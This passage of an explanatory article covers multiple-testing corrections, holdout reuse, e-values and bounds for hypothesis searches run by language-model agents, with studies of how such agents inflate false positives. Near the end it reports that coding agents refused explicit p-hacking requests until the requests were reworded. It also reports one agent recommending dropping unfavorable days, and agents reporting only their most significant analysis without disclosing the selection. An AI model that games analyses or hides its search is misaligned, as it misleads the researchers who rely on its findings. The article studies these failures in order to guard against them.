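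| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni cutoff | Holm cutoff | Benjamini-Hochberg cutoff | Benjamini-Yekutieli cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.00083 | 0.00083 | 0.00083 | 0.00018 |
| 2 | 0.0011 | 0.00083 | 0.00085 | 0.00167 | 0.00036 |
| 3 | 0.0024 | 0.00083 | 0.00086 | 0.00250 | 0.00053 |
| 4 | 0.0031 | 0.00083 | 0.00088 | 0.00333 | 0.00071 |
| 5 | 0.009 | 0.00083 | 0.00089 | 0.00417 | 0.00089 |
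| Rules kept | | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 |

The false discovery rate is the false share of the kept rules, averaged over many searches. With four rules kept, the false share of this list can only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent. If all 60 rules are worthless, anything the procedure keeps is false, so the false discovery rate equals the family-wise error rate. Benjamini-Hochberg is more lenient than Holm only when some rules are real. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) uses Benjamini-Hochberg for this reason, to look for patterns in how automatic edits change a prompt's performance.

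Benjamini-Hochberg assumes that the p-values are independent or depend on each other in a particular positive way, roughly that luck which helps one rule tends to help the others. Rules with similar wordings usually fit this assumption, but a batch that contains both a rule and its opposite may not. The *Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure* works under any dependence. It divides each Benjamini-Hochberg cutoff by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/60, or about 4.68. In the example it keeps no rules, and its cutoffs are stricter than Bonferroni's for the first four ranks.

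Other procedures estimate the dependence among tests from the data instead of assuming the worst case. The framework in *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* does this by resampling and controls the chance of making k or more false discoveries. The researcher chooses k, so someone who can tolerate two false discoveries would set it to three. The guarantee is approximate and requires a reasonably large sample.

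An adaptive search has no complete list of p-values to sort. Sargsyan (2025), in *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery*, applies a procedure for this situation called LORD, which keeps a running allowance for error. Each test uses up part of the allowance, and each discovery adds to it. In the paper's example, the first hypothesis has a p-value of 0.00009 and passes a cutoff of 0.00027. That discovery raises the next cutoff to 0.0025. The second hypothesis has a p-value of 0.048, so it fails, although it would have passed an ordinary test with a cutoff of 0.05.

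In a simulation with 2,000 hypotheses, testing each one at 0.05 gave a false discovery rate of 41 percent, while Sargsyan's system kept it near 1 percent. The target was 5 percent, so the system was stricter than necessary and probably missed some real effects. LORD also requires the p-value of each worthless hypothesis to be independent of earlier decisions. Sargsyan ensures this by giving every hypothesis its own part of the validation set, which leaves less data for each test. With 60 hypotheses and 6,000 reviews, each test gets 100 reviews.

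### What number to use for m

Bonferroni, Holm and both Benjamini procedures require the number of tests, m. A cancer researcher asked how to make such corrections in the forum post *How to correct for multiplicity with AI-generated models?* The researcher used to count the genes and outcomes in a hand-built model, but planned to give the data to an AI system that would choose the hypotheses and models. "The AI is iterating through a huge number of, well, everything," the researcher wrote.

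A sensible rule is to count every hypothesis that the analyst would have reported if its p-value had been small enough. This includes drafts that the system dropped because of a poor score, but not drafts that it dropped for being vague before any scoring, because luck in the data played no part in that decision. If the 60 rules in the example were the best of 300 that a program had scored, Bonferroni's cutoff would be 0.00017, and even the rule with a p-value of 0.0004 would fail.

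Often nobody has kept the discarded versions of an analysis. *Vibe Econometrics and the Analysis Contract* (2026) calls this "invisible forking". An AI assistant can produce a new version in seconds instead of hours, it does not point out that it has tried others, and no record exists unless the analyst makes one. In one of the paper's examples, the last of an analyst's series of analyses is restricted to continuously enrolled members and gives a 9 percent reduction with p = 0.01. If ten earlier versions could have been reported instead, the Bonferroni correction would require a p-value below 0.0045.

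A reader of the final report is unlikely to notice the problem. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), researchers gave AI agents different personas and had them answer the same question from the same data. The agents often reached opposite conclusions that matched their personas' beliefs. Yet an independent AI reviewer passed 86 percent of their reports, and a majority of human experts passed 78 percent. The researchers propose running many agents and logging every analysis to show how much the answer varies. Such a log would not show how many analyses someone else ran before publishing one.

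Counting paraphrases as separate tests makes Bonferroni too strict. In the earlier case of 20 worthless ideas in three wordings each, a cutoff of 0.05/60 holds the family-wise error rate to 1.7 percent instead of 5. The analyst can merge paraphrases and use m = 20, but has to do so before seeing the scores, because keeping the best-scoring wording of each idea would be another selection.

With Benjamini-Hochberg, paraphrases of a true rule can make false rules more likely to pass. Suppose ten of the 60 rules are wordings of one very strong effect, and the other 50 are worthless and independent. The ten wordings all pass, so the cutoff for the next rule is 11 × 0.05/60, or 0.0092. At least one worthless rule passes in about 37 percent of such searches. If the analyst first merges the ten wordings into one, the next cutoff is 0.0020 and the chance falls to about 10 percent. In both cases the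 procedure controls the share of passing rules that are false, but without merging it counts the same true idea ten times.

Candidates that a model rejects while reasoning are even harder to count. Many current models reason at length before they answer, and the user may not see that reasoning. The rejected candidates don't matter, however many there were, if the model had only the user's question to work from. But if it also had the texts and their labels, it may have rejected some candidates because they fitted those texts poorly. Each such rejection is an informal, unlogged test, so the number of written rules is then only a lower limit for m.

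The same problem arises whenever the data suggested the rule. Suppose a proposer reads 200 reviews and notices that "parking" appears in nine fake ones and one real one. If the rule had been chosen in advance, a split this lopsided would have about a 1 percent chance of occurring by luck. But reviews contain thousands of different words, so a few will probably split this way by luck. The relevant m is the number of patterns the proposer could have noticed, even if it wrote down only one. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) points out that even a single reported analysis is one of many that the analyst might have run had the data looked different.

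One solution is to fix the list of hypotheses in advance. The framework in *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* tests about 10,000 features from an existing dictionary, and a language model then describes the significant ones. This makes m known, but Bonferroni's cutoff would be 0.000005, which is one reason the framework uses less strict procedures. The researcher can also preregister the choice of dictionary by announcing it publicly before the analysis. A related correction in finance, the deflated Sharpe ratio, also needs an estimate of how many strategies someone tried.

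### Testing only the survivors on new data

A fresh holdout makes most of this counting unnecessary. Suppose a program scores 1,000 rules on a validation set and sends the best five to a holdout. Luck in the holdout is independent of luck in the validation set, so the five rules can be tested as if they had been written in advance. A worthless rule among them has a 5 percent chance of passing a test at 0.05, no matter how many rules it beat earlier. Bonferroni's cutoff for the five tests is 0.05/5, or 0.01, regardless of any discarded drafts or hidden reasoning.

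The analyst has to count all five rules, including those that fail, and finalize their wording before opening the holdout. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* follows this approach, counting a hypothesis as valid only if it is significant in a regression on held-out data after a Bonferroni correction. Stensrud (2026), in *Sample splitting for valid statistical inference in target trial emulations*, recommends the same split of the data for medical studies that use existing records. Investigators explore one part of the data freely, settle on a protocol, and apply it to the other part, much as drug developers move from pilot studies to a final trial.

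Splitting the data between selecting rules and testing them reduces power. Suppose an analyst has 400 reviews and 60 rules, one with a true accuracy of 60 percent and the rest worthless. If all 60 were written without looking at the reviews, the analyst can test them on the full 400 with a Bonferroni correction and will detect the real rule 81 percent of the time. If the analyst instead uses 200 reviews to pick the best five rules and the other 200 to test them, the real rule reaches the last five about 92 percent of the time and then passes about 70 percent of the time, for an overall chance of 64 percent. Testing only the top rule gives 61 percent. But if the proposer wrote the rules after reading the reviews, the test on all 400 is invalid and the 81 percent figure does not apply.

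Statisticians have developed methods that use all the data and still account for the selection. *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (2026), a review, describes confidence intervals that remain valid however the statistical model was chosen, but are wider. Other methods calculate how likely the result is given that the procedure selected this particular hypothesis. In simulations for *Pseudo-marginal Sampling for Selective Inference* (2026), one such method had much higher power than data splitting. The comparison put splitting at a disadvantage, because the version tested left very little information for the final test. The noise in the data used for that test had about 45 times the variance of the noise in the original data.

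Using these methods also requires knowing what the selection procedure would have done with other data. Researchers can work this out for a regression, but it would take a lot of computation for a language model that reads thousands of texts. According to *Inference conditional on selection* (2026), a review of the field, splitting the data needs no special method and allows any exploration in the first part. It fails when the second part has no information about the selected hypothesis. For example, if all of one senator's speeches are in the first part, a rule about that senator can't be tested on the second.

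### E-values and repeated tests of one hypothesis

Checking a p-value repeatedly and stopping when the result looks good makes false positives more likely. If a researcher tests accumulating data after each of five equal batches and stops as soon as p is below 0.05, the chance of a false positive is about 14 percent instead of 5. An *e-value* is a measure of evidence designed for this situation. It is never negative and averages at most 1 if there is no true effect. It is like the money held by a gambler who starts with $1 and bets against the claim that there is no effect. If the claim is true, the gambler cannot expect to make a profit.

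A quantity that is never negative and averages at most 1 reaches 20 or more at most one time in 20. An e-value of 20 therefore corresponds to a 5 percent error level, and in general the threshold for an error level α is 1/α. If each new e-value still averages at most 1 given all earlier results, their product does too. The researcher can therefore multiply the e-values from successive tests and stop at any time.

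Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, used e-values to build POPPER, a system in which language models test a hypothesis in several different ways. It converts each p-value by a formula that, with the usual setting, is

e = 0.5 / √p

A p-value of 0.01 becomes 5, so two such results multiply to 25 and pass the threshold of 20. A p-value of 0.25 becomes 1 and leaves the product unchanged, and a larger p-value reduces it. This flexibility reduces power when there is only one test, because a single p-value must be below 0.000625 to pass 20.

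In each round, a language model proposes a test of something that should be true if the main hypothesis is. It sees the table and column names and the results of earlier tests, but not the data itself. Another model checks that the test is relevant, and a third writes and runs code to get a p-value. For the hypothesis that the gene ZAP70 regulates an immune signal called interleukin-2, the first test gave p = 1.0 and reduced the total to 0.5. The second gave p = 0.0088 and raised it to 2.67. The third produced no p-value, and the fourth gave p = 0.00047 and brought the total to 30.78. That total implies that the third test was counted as a factor of 0.5, the same as a test with p = 1.

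The guarantee has three conditions. If the main hypothesis is false, every claim tested on its behalf must also be false. The choice of each test must not depend on data that the system has yet to use. The decision to stop must depend only on past results. The first condition is the hardest to ensure with language models. A gene might be more active in immune tissue for reasons unrelated to interleukin-2, and finding this would count as evidence for a false hypothesis.

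To measure POPPER's error rate, Huang and colleagues shuffled the columns of their datasets so that no real relationships remained. They ran POPPER with a target error rate of 10 percent and counted how often it accepted a hypothesis. They also measured its power on hypotheses they had good reason to believe.

| Version | Error rate, mixed research topics | Error rate, interleukin-2 | Error rate, interferon-gamma |
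|---|---|---|---|
| POPPER | 10.3% | 8.2% | 8.5% |
| Without the relevance check | 13.4% | 34.0% | 30.0% |
| Fisher's method instead of e-values | 31.1% | 26.4% | 17.3% |

POPPER's error rates were close to the target, with one slightly above it, and its power was between 58 and 64 percent. Fisher's method, an older way of combining p-values that assumes independent tests and a fixed stopping point, had much higher error rates. The main results used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, POPPER's error rate rose to 23 percent on the mixed topics and 78 percent on interleukin-2. The mathematics was identical, so the weaker model must have been violating the conditions it requires, for example by proposing irrelevant tests or miscalculating p-values.

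POPPER controls the error from testing one hypothesis repeatedly, but it does not correct for choosing among many hypotheses, which Huang and colleagues list as a limitation. If POPPER tests 1,000 hypotheses, each at the 5 percent level, and 900 of them are false, it could accept 45 false ones. Even if it also accepted all 100 true ones, 31 percent of its discoveries would be false. If it accepted only 60 of the true ones (a power of 60 percent), 43 percent would be false.

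### E-values for many hypotheses

The *e-BH procedure* adapts Benjamini-Hochberg to e-values. It sorts the hypotheses from the largest e-value to the smallest and finds the largest k for which

k × (k-th largest e-value) ≥ m/α

e-BH then keeps the first k hypotheses. Like Benjamini-Yekutieli, it controls the false discovery rate under any dependence, but it requires strong evidence. With 60 hypotheses and a 5 percent target, a single discovery needs an e-value of at least 1,200, and four discoveries need at least 300 each. The smallest p-value in the list of 60 converts to an e-value of only 25, so e-BH keeps nothing. The method is more useful when evidence can accumulate, since five separate results at p = 0.01 combine to give an e-value of 3,125.

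In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) used e-BH in searches where one AI model looks for patterns in another's behavior. One task was to find dishes for which a model writes longer recipes in French than in English. When the researchers relied on the searching model's own judgment of what it had found, 40 to 95 percent of its discoveries were false, depending on the method. They estimated these rates by trying to replicate each discovery with 100 new queries.

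They then used half of each search's queries to propose patterns and the other half to test them with a version of e-BH that gains power when the distribution of the e-values is known. This lowered the false discovery rate to around the 10 percent target, but it also reduced the number of true discoveries by an average of 36 percent for the same number of queries. Fresh data is easier to get here than in a fixed archive because the system can always query the model again, but each query uses part of the budget.

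E-BH requires an upper limit on m, the number of hypotheses, before the search starts. If a team allows for 200 hypotheses and tests only 60, it needs 3.3 times as much evidence as it would with a limit of 60. DISCO, a method by Madras and colleagues, uses the number actually tested. To make this valid, DISCO stops testing a hypothesis after three rounds or once its e-value reaches 50. In its standard form, it also hides the results from the part of the system that chooses what to test next, showing only a rough category for each hypothesis. DISCO found more true patterns than comparable methods with the same target error rate.

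### Limiting what the search learns

Hiding exact results can also protect a validation set that a search uses many times. According to *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (Arora and Zhang, 2021), if someone designs t models before scoring any of them on n test cases, the largest error among their scores grows roughly like √(ln t / n). If each model can depend on the scores of earlier ones, the error can grow like √(t/n). With 1,000 models and 10,000 cases, these formulas give 2.6 and 32 percentage points, leaving out constant factors.

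Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed the *reusable holdout* in 2015 to reduce this error. The analyst has a training set and consults the holdout through a program. For each rule, the program compares the scores on the two sets. If they are close, it returns the training score, which reveals almost nothing new about the holdout. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the holdout score with random noise added. The program also adds noise to the threshold and stops after a set number of large differences. Methods of this family reduce the worst-case error to roughly t^(1/4)/√n, or 5.6 points in the example above. This guarantee holds only if the analyst has no other access to the holdout. The noise can hide small improvements, especially when the holdout is small.

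The *Ladder*, which Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt designed for machine-learning competitions in 2015, releases even less information. It tracks the best score so far. When a new entry beats that score by a clear margin, it publishes the new score, rounded. Otherwise it repeats the old one. The Ladder guarantees the accuracy of the best published score but not of every entry's score, and contestants do not learn about small improvements.

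The Ladder would stop the majority-vote attack on the 60 worthless rules. The attack works only if the attacker knows whether each rule scores above or below 50 percent. If the rules arrive in random order, fewer than five set a new record on average. For most of the others, the attacker learns only that the rule did not beat the leader, which is not enough to tell whether to reverse it.

A more general bound depends on how many different messages the search could have received about the validation set. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, state it as follows. Suppose the final rule depends on the validation set only through one of M possible messages, and the way each message leads to a rule is fixed without using that set. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, the gap between the rule's validation accuracy and its true accuracy is at most

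√( ln(2M/δ) / (2n) )

The proof uses the same reasoning as the Bonferroni correction. For one rule fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability of a gap larger than ε by 2 exp(−2nε²). There are at most M possible rules, so the probability that at least one of them has such a gap is at most 2M exp(−2nε²). Setting this expression equal to δ and solving for ε gives the bound.

For a choice among 60 fixed rules with δ = 0.05, the bound is about 14 points with 200 cases and 3 points with 5,000. For the majority vote, where M is 2⁶⁰, the bound is 34 points with 200 cases, well above the attack's actual gap of about 17 points. With 5,000 cases, the bound for the vote is under 7 points. Because M appears inside a logarithm, the bound can be small even for an enormous number of possible rules if there is enough data.

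The bound also applies to adaptive searches if the feedback is limited. Bertran and colleagues use a version of the Ladder that reports only whether each new model beat the previous best. They also tested whether AI agents can still find good models with so little feedback. The search may make up to 50 attempts, so about 14 million sequences of answers could lead to the seventh improvement. With 5,000 validation cases, the bound is 2.4 points for the first model and 4.7 points for the seventh improvement. With 200 cases, the bound at the seventh improvement would be about 23 points, too wide for most purposes.

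### Replacing the count with a language model's prior

The bound treats all M possibilities equally, but a researcher can give plausible rules a larger share of the permitted error. Let P(h) be a probability assigned to each possible rule before anyone looks at the validation set, with the probabilities adding up to at most 1. The bound for a rule h becomes

√( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(2/δ)) / (2n) )

If every rule has probability 1/M, the bounds are the same as before. Otherwise, rules with probability above 1/M have narrower bounds, and rules with probability below 1/M have wider ones.

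A language model can supply these probabilities because it assigns a probability to any text. Suppose a rule is 12 tokens long, where a token is a word or part of a word, and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens. With 5,000 cases, the bound is about 12 points if we treat every 12-token string as equally likely, and about 6 points if the model gives each token in the rule an average probability of about one in 20.

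*Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization* (Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) applies a related formula to prompts that tell an image classifier what to look for. A program built each prompt one token at a time, choosing whichever token most improved accuracy on the training images. In one test on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, the best prompts had an error of 2.3 percent on the training images and 2.8 percent on new ones. Weighting all possible prompts equally gave an upper bound of 12.8 percent on the true error, and weighting them by a language model's probabilities lowered the bound to 6.3 percent.

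The bounds are much weaker with little data. With only 20 images per category, the equal count gave an upper bound of 168 percent, which is useless because errors cannot exceed 100 percent. The language model's probabilities gave 63 percent, while the actual error on new images was 14 percent. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (Madras, Safyan and Zhang, 2025) improved the probabilities by first telling the language model what task the prompt was for. For a hate-speech classifier tuned on at most 160 examples, its best upper bound on the error was 47 percent, and the actual error was 11 percent. With this little data, the holdout is much more informative than the bound.

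For a hypothesis search, the language model must assign the probabilities without access to the validation set. It can read a separate sample first, because that sample is independent of the data used in the bound. The researcher must also choose the model and its instructions in advance, since picking the prior that gives the winner the narrowest bound afterward would be another selection. Bertran and colleagues say it is still an open question how to build a good prior for the short notes in which AI agents describe their strategies.

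All of these bounds fail if the language model has memorized the validation data. Suppose a model was trained on the 200 reviews and their labels, and a user always sends it the same request for a rule. Only one message is possible, so M is 1 and the bound with 200 cases is just under 10 points. But the model could return a program that looks up each review's label, which would score 100 percent on the validation set and 50 percent on new reviews. The gap would be 50 points because the rule depends on the validation set through the model's training, and M counts only the possible messages. The prior fails for the same reason. A model may assign a rule a high probability because it was trained on the answers, and the formula then gives that rule a narrow bound.

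Arora and Zhang avoid this by imagining a referee who knows everything about the field up to the test set's creation and nothing after it. They measure a model by the number of bits needed to tell this referee how to reproduce it. The explanation can simply mention techniques that were already well known, but it has to spell out later ones, because those may have become popular by doing well on the same test set. A language model trained after the test set's release does not qualify as such a referee.

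Developers often do not disclose their training data, so users usually cannot check for memorization. Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge this limitation for their image classifier, and their bounds are strictly valid only if it was trained without the images used to choose the prompts. Restricting file access does not solve the problem either. Sargsyan's sandbox removes the validation file from the environment where a model's code runs, but Sargsyan notes that the code can still load a public dataset included in a standard software library. The safest data is created after training ends, such as newly collected texts or the outputs of a future model about which the researcher has preregistered predictions.

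## Experiments on data with no true effect

Researchers can measure how often a search produces false discoveries by running it on data in which the true effect is zero, so that every significant result is false. A valid test with a cutoff of 0.05 gives a significant result on 5 percent of such datasets, and any excess over 5 percent is inflation of the false-positive rate.

Researchers can make data with no true effect by simulating random numbers or by shuffling the values within columns of real tables, as in the tests of POPPER. They can also split real customers into two groups at random and treat both groups the same, which keeps the irregularities of real data, such as a few customers who spend far more than the rest. All these designs need many datasets, because each dataset shows only whether the method reported a false effect. With 240 datasets, an observed false-positive rate of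 5 percent has a margin of error of almost three percentage points.

### Ten rounds on the same experiment

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration*, tested language models that revise an analysis after seeing its results. They took records of racing drivers, classified ads, Amazon products and beer reviewers from four real databases. They then randomly assigned each driver, ad, product or reviewer to "treatment" or "control" without changing any outcomes. They did this 60 times per database, which gave 240 experiments for each of eleven models.

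Every analysis tested whether the treatment had changed the same outcome, but the models could choose which facts from before the experiment to adjust for, such as a product's sales over the previous 90 days. Adjustment reduces noise, for example when the treatment group happens to contain more products that were already selling well. In each of ten rounds, a model wrote a short program that defined an adjustment. It then saw the estimated effect, the 95 percent confidence interval and the p-value for every program it had tried. In the last round it chose which analysis to report. According to the instructions, a product team believed in the treatment and wanted to know whether the effect was significant.

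The models reported a significant effect in 11.1 percent of the experiments, with rates for individual models ranging from 9.6 to 12.5 percent. Their first analyses, which they wrote before they received any results, were significant in 7.5 percent of the experiments. The search therefore accounts for 3.6 points of the 6.1-point excess over 5 percent, and the first analyses account for the other 2.5.

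Chance may explain those 2.5 points. If all eleven models worked with the same 240 random assignments, a rate of 7.5 percent means an average of 18 false positives per model instead of the expected 12. Chance alone would produce 18 or more about 6 percent of the time. He and colleagues also ran a larger check with a known effect and 2,000 new assignments. Without selection, intervals from the same kind of calculation contained the true effect 94.9 to 95.0 percent of the time, so the calculation seems sound.

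Ten independent tests at the 0.05 level would produce at least one false positive 40 percent of the time. The observed rate of 11.1 percent is what two or three independent tests would give. All ten programs compare the same two groups and differ only in the adjustment, so their results mostly agree.

The larger check also tested selection without feedback. Two models wrote ten programs per task without learning how earlier ones had performed, and a fixed rule then picked the most misleading of the ten results. The error rate rose from 5 percent to about 8 percent. This is close to the increase in the ten-round search, which suggests that most of the search's increase came from choosing among finished analyses.

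### Lock Before Reveal

He and colleagues propose a rule called *Lock Before Reveal* that lets a model learn from an experiment's results without biasing the final estimate. It divides the experiment into batches and handles each one in the same order:

1. The model proposes a program, using only what it has learned from earlier batches.
2. The system fits its prediction formulas to earlier data and locks both the program and the formulas.
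3. The system reveals the batch's group assignments and outcomes, calculates a score for each unit, and records the scores permanently.
4. The model sees the results and can change its program for later batches, but not for this one.

After the last batch, the average of all the recorded scores is the estimated effect. To see why the order matters, let Y be a customer's spending, μ₁ and μ₀ the predicted spending with and without the treatment, and e the probability of being treated. The customer's score is

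if treated: μ₁ − μ₀ + (Y − μ₁)/e

if not treated: μ₁ − μ₀ − (Y − μ₀)/(1 − e)

Suppose a customer will spend $10 whether or not they are treated, and a coin toss decides the group, so e is 0.5. Formula A predicts $12 with the treatment and $9 without it. Its score is −1 if the customer is treated and +1 if not. These average to zero, which is the true effect, even though the formula predicts an effect of $3. Formula B predicts $9 in both cases, and its scores are +2 and −2, which also average to zero.

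Now suppose an analyst sees the group and the spending before picking the formula with the higher score. The analyst picks B for a treated customer, which gives +2, and A for an untreated one, which gives +1. The average is 1.5, although the treatment does nothing. Locking the formula in advance prevents this choice. He and colleagues prove that the estimate then stays unbiased however the model searches. Good predictions still help because they make the scores vary less, which narrows the confidence interval.

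Under this rule, the models' false-positive rate was 6.8 percent, about the same as for their first analyses. He and colleagues then took the programs the models had proposed under the rule, ran them all on the complete data, and reported the most significant result. The rate rose again, to between 8.8 and 12.1 percent depending on the model. Since the programs were the same, the rule's protection against false positives must come from the timing.

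The rule also makes better use of the data than setting part of it aside. In experiments with a real effect, He and colleagues compared it with a search that chose programs on three of the ten batches and estimated the effect on the other seven. That search gave intervals 2 to 7 percent wider than those with no adjustment. A fuller version of Lock Before Reveal, which keeps every program that improves predictions on a new batch, gave intervals 13 to 17 percent narrower than those with no adjustment.

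The proof requires that the experimenter assign the treatment at random with known probabilities, and that nobody use a batch's results before its analysis is locked. The system also needs some earlier randomized data, such as a pilot study, to fit its first formulas. A collection of congressional speeches meets neither condition of the proof, because nobody assigned the speakers to parties at random and the speeches are already public. A hypothesis search on newly collected texts could still meet the second condition by locking its best rule before each batch arrives. The average score across batches would then fairly measure the sequence of rules, though not the last rule alone.

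Nor does the rule protect an analyst who switches to a different outcome or subgroup partway through, because that changes the effect being estimated.

### Agents that also choose what to test

False positives are much more common when a language model has more freedom. Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, gave four AI agents 700 months of simulated investment returns and eight possible predictors. Each agent built a forecasting model and judged whether it would beat a simple historical average. In 110 of the datasets, none of the predictors had any connection with returns, so judging that the model would beat the average was a false positive. The false positive rate on these datasets was 16 percent for GPT-6.1 Sol, 34 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Qwen3-32B and 44 percent for GPT-6.1 Terra, compared with 8 percent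 for a conventional regression test with Holm's correction.

Liu's instructions did not set a significance level, so these rates partly reflect how little evidence each agent required. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) found that in the vast majority of cases where agents answered "yes" on data without an effect, the agent had misunderstood statistical significance or had tried several models and relied on the most significant one.

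The highest rates of false positives come from Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*. They gave four agents simulated data in which every effect was zero and asked for a compelling finding. The agents reported a significant result between 54 and 98 percent of the time. With independent tests of null effects at the 0.05 level, the chance of at least one significant result reaches 54 percent after about 15 tests and 98 percent after about 76.

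| Study | What the models could choose | False positives | Comparison on similar data |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | How to adjust one fixed comparison | 11.1% | 7.5% for the first analysis |
| Liu | Predictors, forecasting model and standard of evidence | 16–44% | 8% for a conventional test |
| Gunsilius and colleagues | Which finding to report | 54–98% | Near 5% after correction |

The studies also used different models and instructions, so freedom of choice may not explain the whole difference. The request for a compelling finding probably contributed.

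Some agents in the third study corrected their own p-values for multiple testing, but this did not make the results valid. An agent that decides which tests to count after seeing the data can leave out much of its search. Gunsilius and colleagues instead estimate the effect of the search by running the agent again. They take the code for the reported analysis and run it on many random subsamples of the data. They then restart the agent on some subsamples where this code gives a p-value at least as small as the reported one, and on others where it gives a larger one. The corrected p-value is

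p × λ, where λ = (chance of choosing this analysis when its p-value is that small) / (overall chance of choosing it)

If an agent chooses an analysis on 80 percent of the favorable subsamples but 40 percent of all subsamples, λ is 2, and a p-value of 0.03 becomes 0.06. If the agent always chooses the same analysis, λ is 1 and the p-value stays at 0.03.

This method reveals selection that an agent may not report. On data about immigration and support for welfare, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to limit its search, yet it chose its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant. On data from a well-known study of the minimum wage, Claude Sonnet 5.5 consistently chose the same analysis. The method works only if the agent describes its analyses accurately and its way of choosing stays stable as the dataset grows. It is also slow, because choosing an analysis took the agent up to 157,000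 times as long as running the analysis code.

### The judge as a second source of freedom

In these studies the outcomes were numbers that everyone accepted. When the data are texts, the results also depend on the judge, and a researcher can change the judge instead of the hypothesis.

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) collected 37 labeling tasks, such as identifying a text's political position, from 21 published social science studies. They had 18 language models label the texts using several wordings of the instructions. They then used these labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones, and compared the conclusions with those from human labels.

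For 94.4 percent of the hypotheses with no true difference, at least one combination of model and instructions gave a significant result. This is how often a determined researcher could find one, but it is weak evidence of how often an ordinary researcher would be wrong. "No true difference" means that the human labels showed no significant difference, so a few of these hypotheses may be true. The choice of model and instructions can also hide real effects. For 98.1 percent of the true differences, some combination gave a result that was not significant, and for 68.3 percent, some combination gave a significant difference in the wrong direction.

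Baumann and colleagues also estimated the risk for a researcher who picks a reasonable combination without looking for a particular result. Such a researcher would reach the wrong conclusion for about 31 percent of hypotheses with the best models tested and for about half with the smallest. Missed effects were more common than false ones. Careful wording helped little, since differences between instructions explained less than 1 percent of the variation in risk. Differences between tasks explained 21 percent.

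A judge's bias, unlike sampling error, does not shrink as the dataset grows. Suppose a property is absent from two groups of texts, but the judge wrongly finds it in 8 percent of one group and 4 percent of the other. The difference has a p-value of about 0.09 with 200 texts per group, and below one in a million with 2,000. Correcting for the number of hypotheses does not remove this bias, nor does testing on a holdout labeled by the same judge.

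When Baumann and colleagues used 100 human labels and no machine labels, the false-positive rate was around 10 percent, compared with 30 to 40 percent when they simply combined human and machine labels. Statistical methods that use the human labels to correct the machine labels reduced false positives to the intended level, but increased the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points.

### Preregistering for a model that does not exist yet

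A researcher who preregisters an analysis of new data cannot adjust it to fit the results, because the data do not exist yet. This protection is weaker when a language model labels the data, since the researcher can try many instructions on an available model before registering the one that works. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes registering the analysis for a future model. The researcher develops the procedure on current models, then registers the exact instructions, the settings, the statistical test and the criteria for a qualifying model. The first qualifying model released afterward labels the data for the final analysis.

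They tested this on two tasks with known answers. One was to find AI-written texts among 100 scientific peer reviews from 2020, which they assumed people had written because the reviews predate widely available language models. The other was to compare food diaries from two consecutive days and decide which day had fewer calories. In the full dataset, the second day had fewer calories half the time. They used 20 models and 11 setups, some of which steered the model toward the false conclusion. They counted a setup as a successful manipulation if the model labeled at least 3 percent of the reviews as AI-written, or picked the second day for at least 53 percent of the diary pairs.

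| Task | Successful manipulations | Failed on the next model |
|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 23 | 17 (73.9%) |
| Food diaries | 44 | 32 (72.7%) |

Thomas and colleagues also preregistered their own experiment in March 2026. Seven setups had worked on the latest model before registration, and six of them failed on the first qualifying model released afterward.

The food-diary result is hard to interpret because the threshold of 53 percent is low. A model guessing at random on 100 pairs would reach it about 31 percent of the time, so a second guessing model would miss it 69 percent of the time, which is close to the observed 72.7 percent. Thomas and colleagues note that significance would require 59 percent, which only two of the results reached. The peer reviews are better evidence because every "AI-written" label there is an error. About a quarter of those manipulations also worked on the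 next model, so some probably mislead several models in the same way.

The delay would usually be short. The median wait for a qualifying model was about ten days for a researcher registering on a random day in the period studied. Real effects that one model detected were about as likely to reappear with the next model as in a repeat with the same one. But because the texts stay the same, if a pattern exists in a sample of 200 reviews by luck, a new model that labels them correctly will find it too.

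### Pressure and ordinary mistakes

Models can also inflate results because a user wants them to. In *Do Claude Code and Codex p-Hack?*, Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026) ran 640 sessions with two coding agents to study p-hacking, which means changing an analysis until it gives a significant result. The agents refused explicit requests to p-hack, but rewording the request got around the refusals.

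Similar requests occur in practice. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) reports that an agent that helped staff analyze product experiments sometimes recommended dropping the days with unfavorable results.

*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* measured how instructions affected the conclusions of 4,946 automated analyses. Four models each tested three hypotheses on real data, including whether soccer referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. The instructions ranged from describing the hypothesis as implausible to encouraging a search for support. Between these extremes, the share of analyses that supported the hypothesis rose by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset. Calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible, without further encouragement, made a modest difference. An AI auditor rejected 57 percent of the analyses from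 the group most strongly encouraged to find support, compared with 23 percent under neutral instructions, but the analyses that passed still differed by group.

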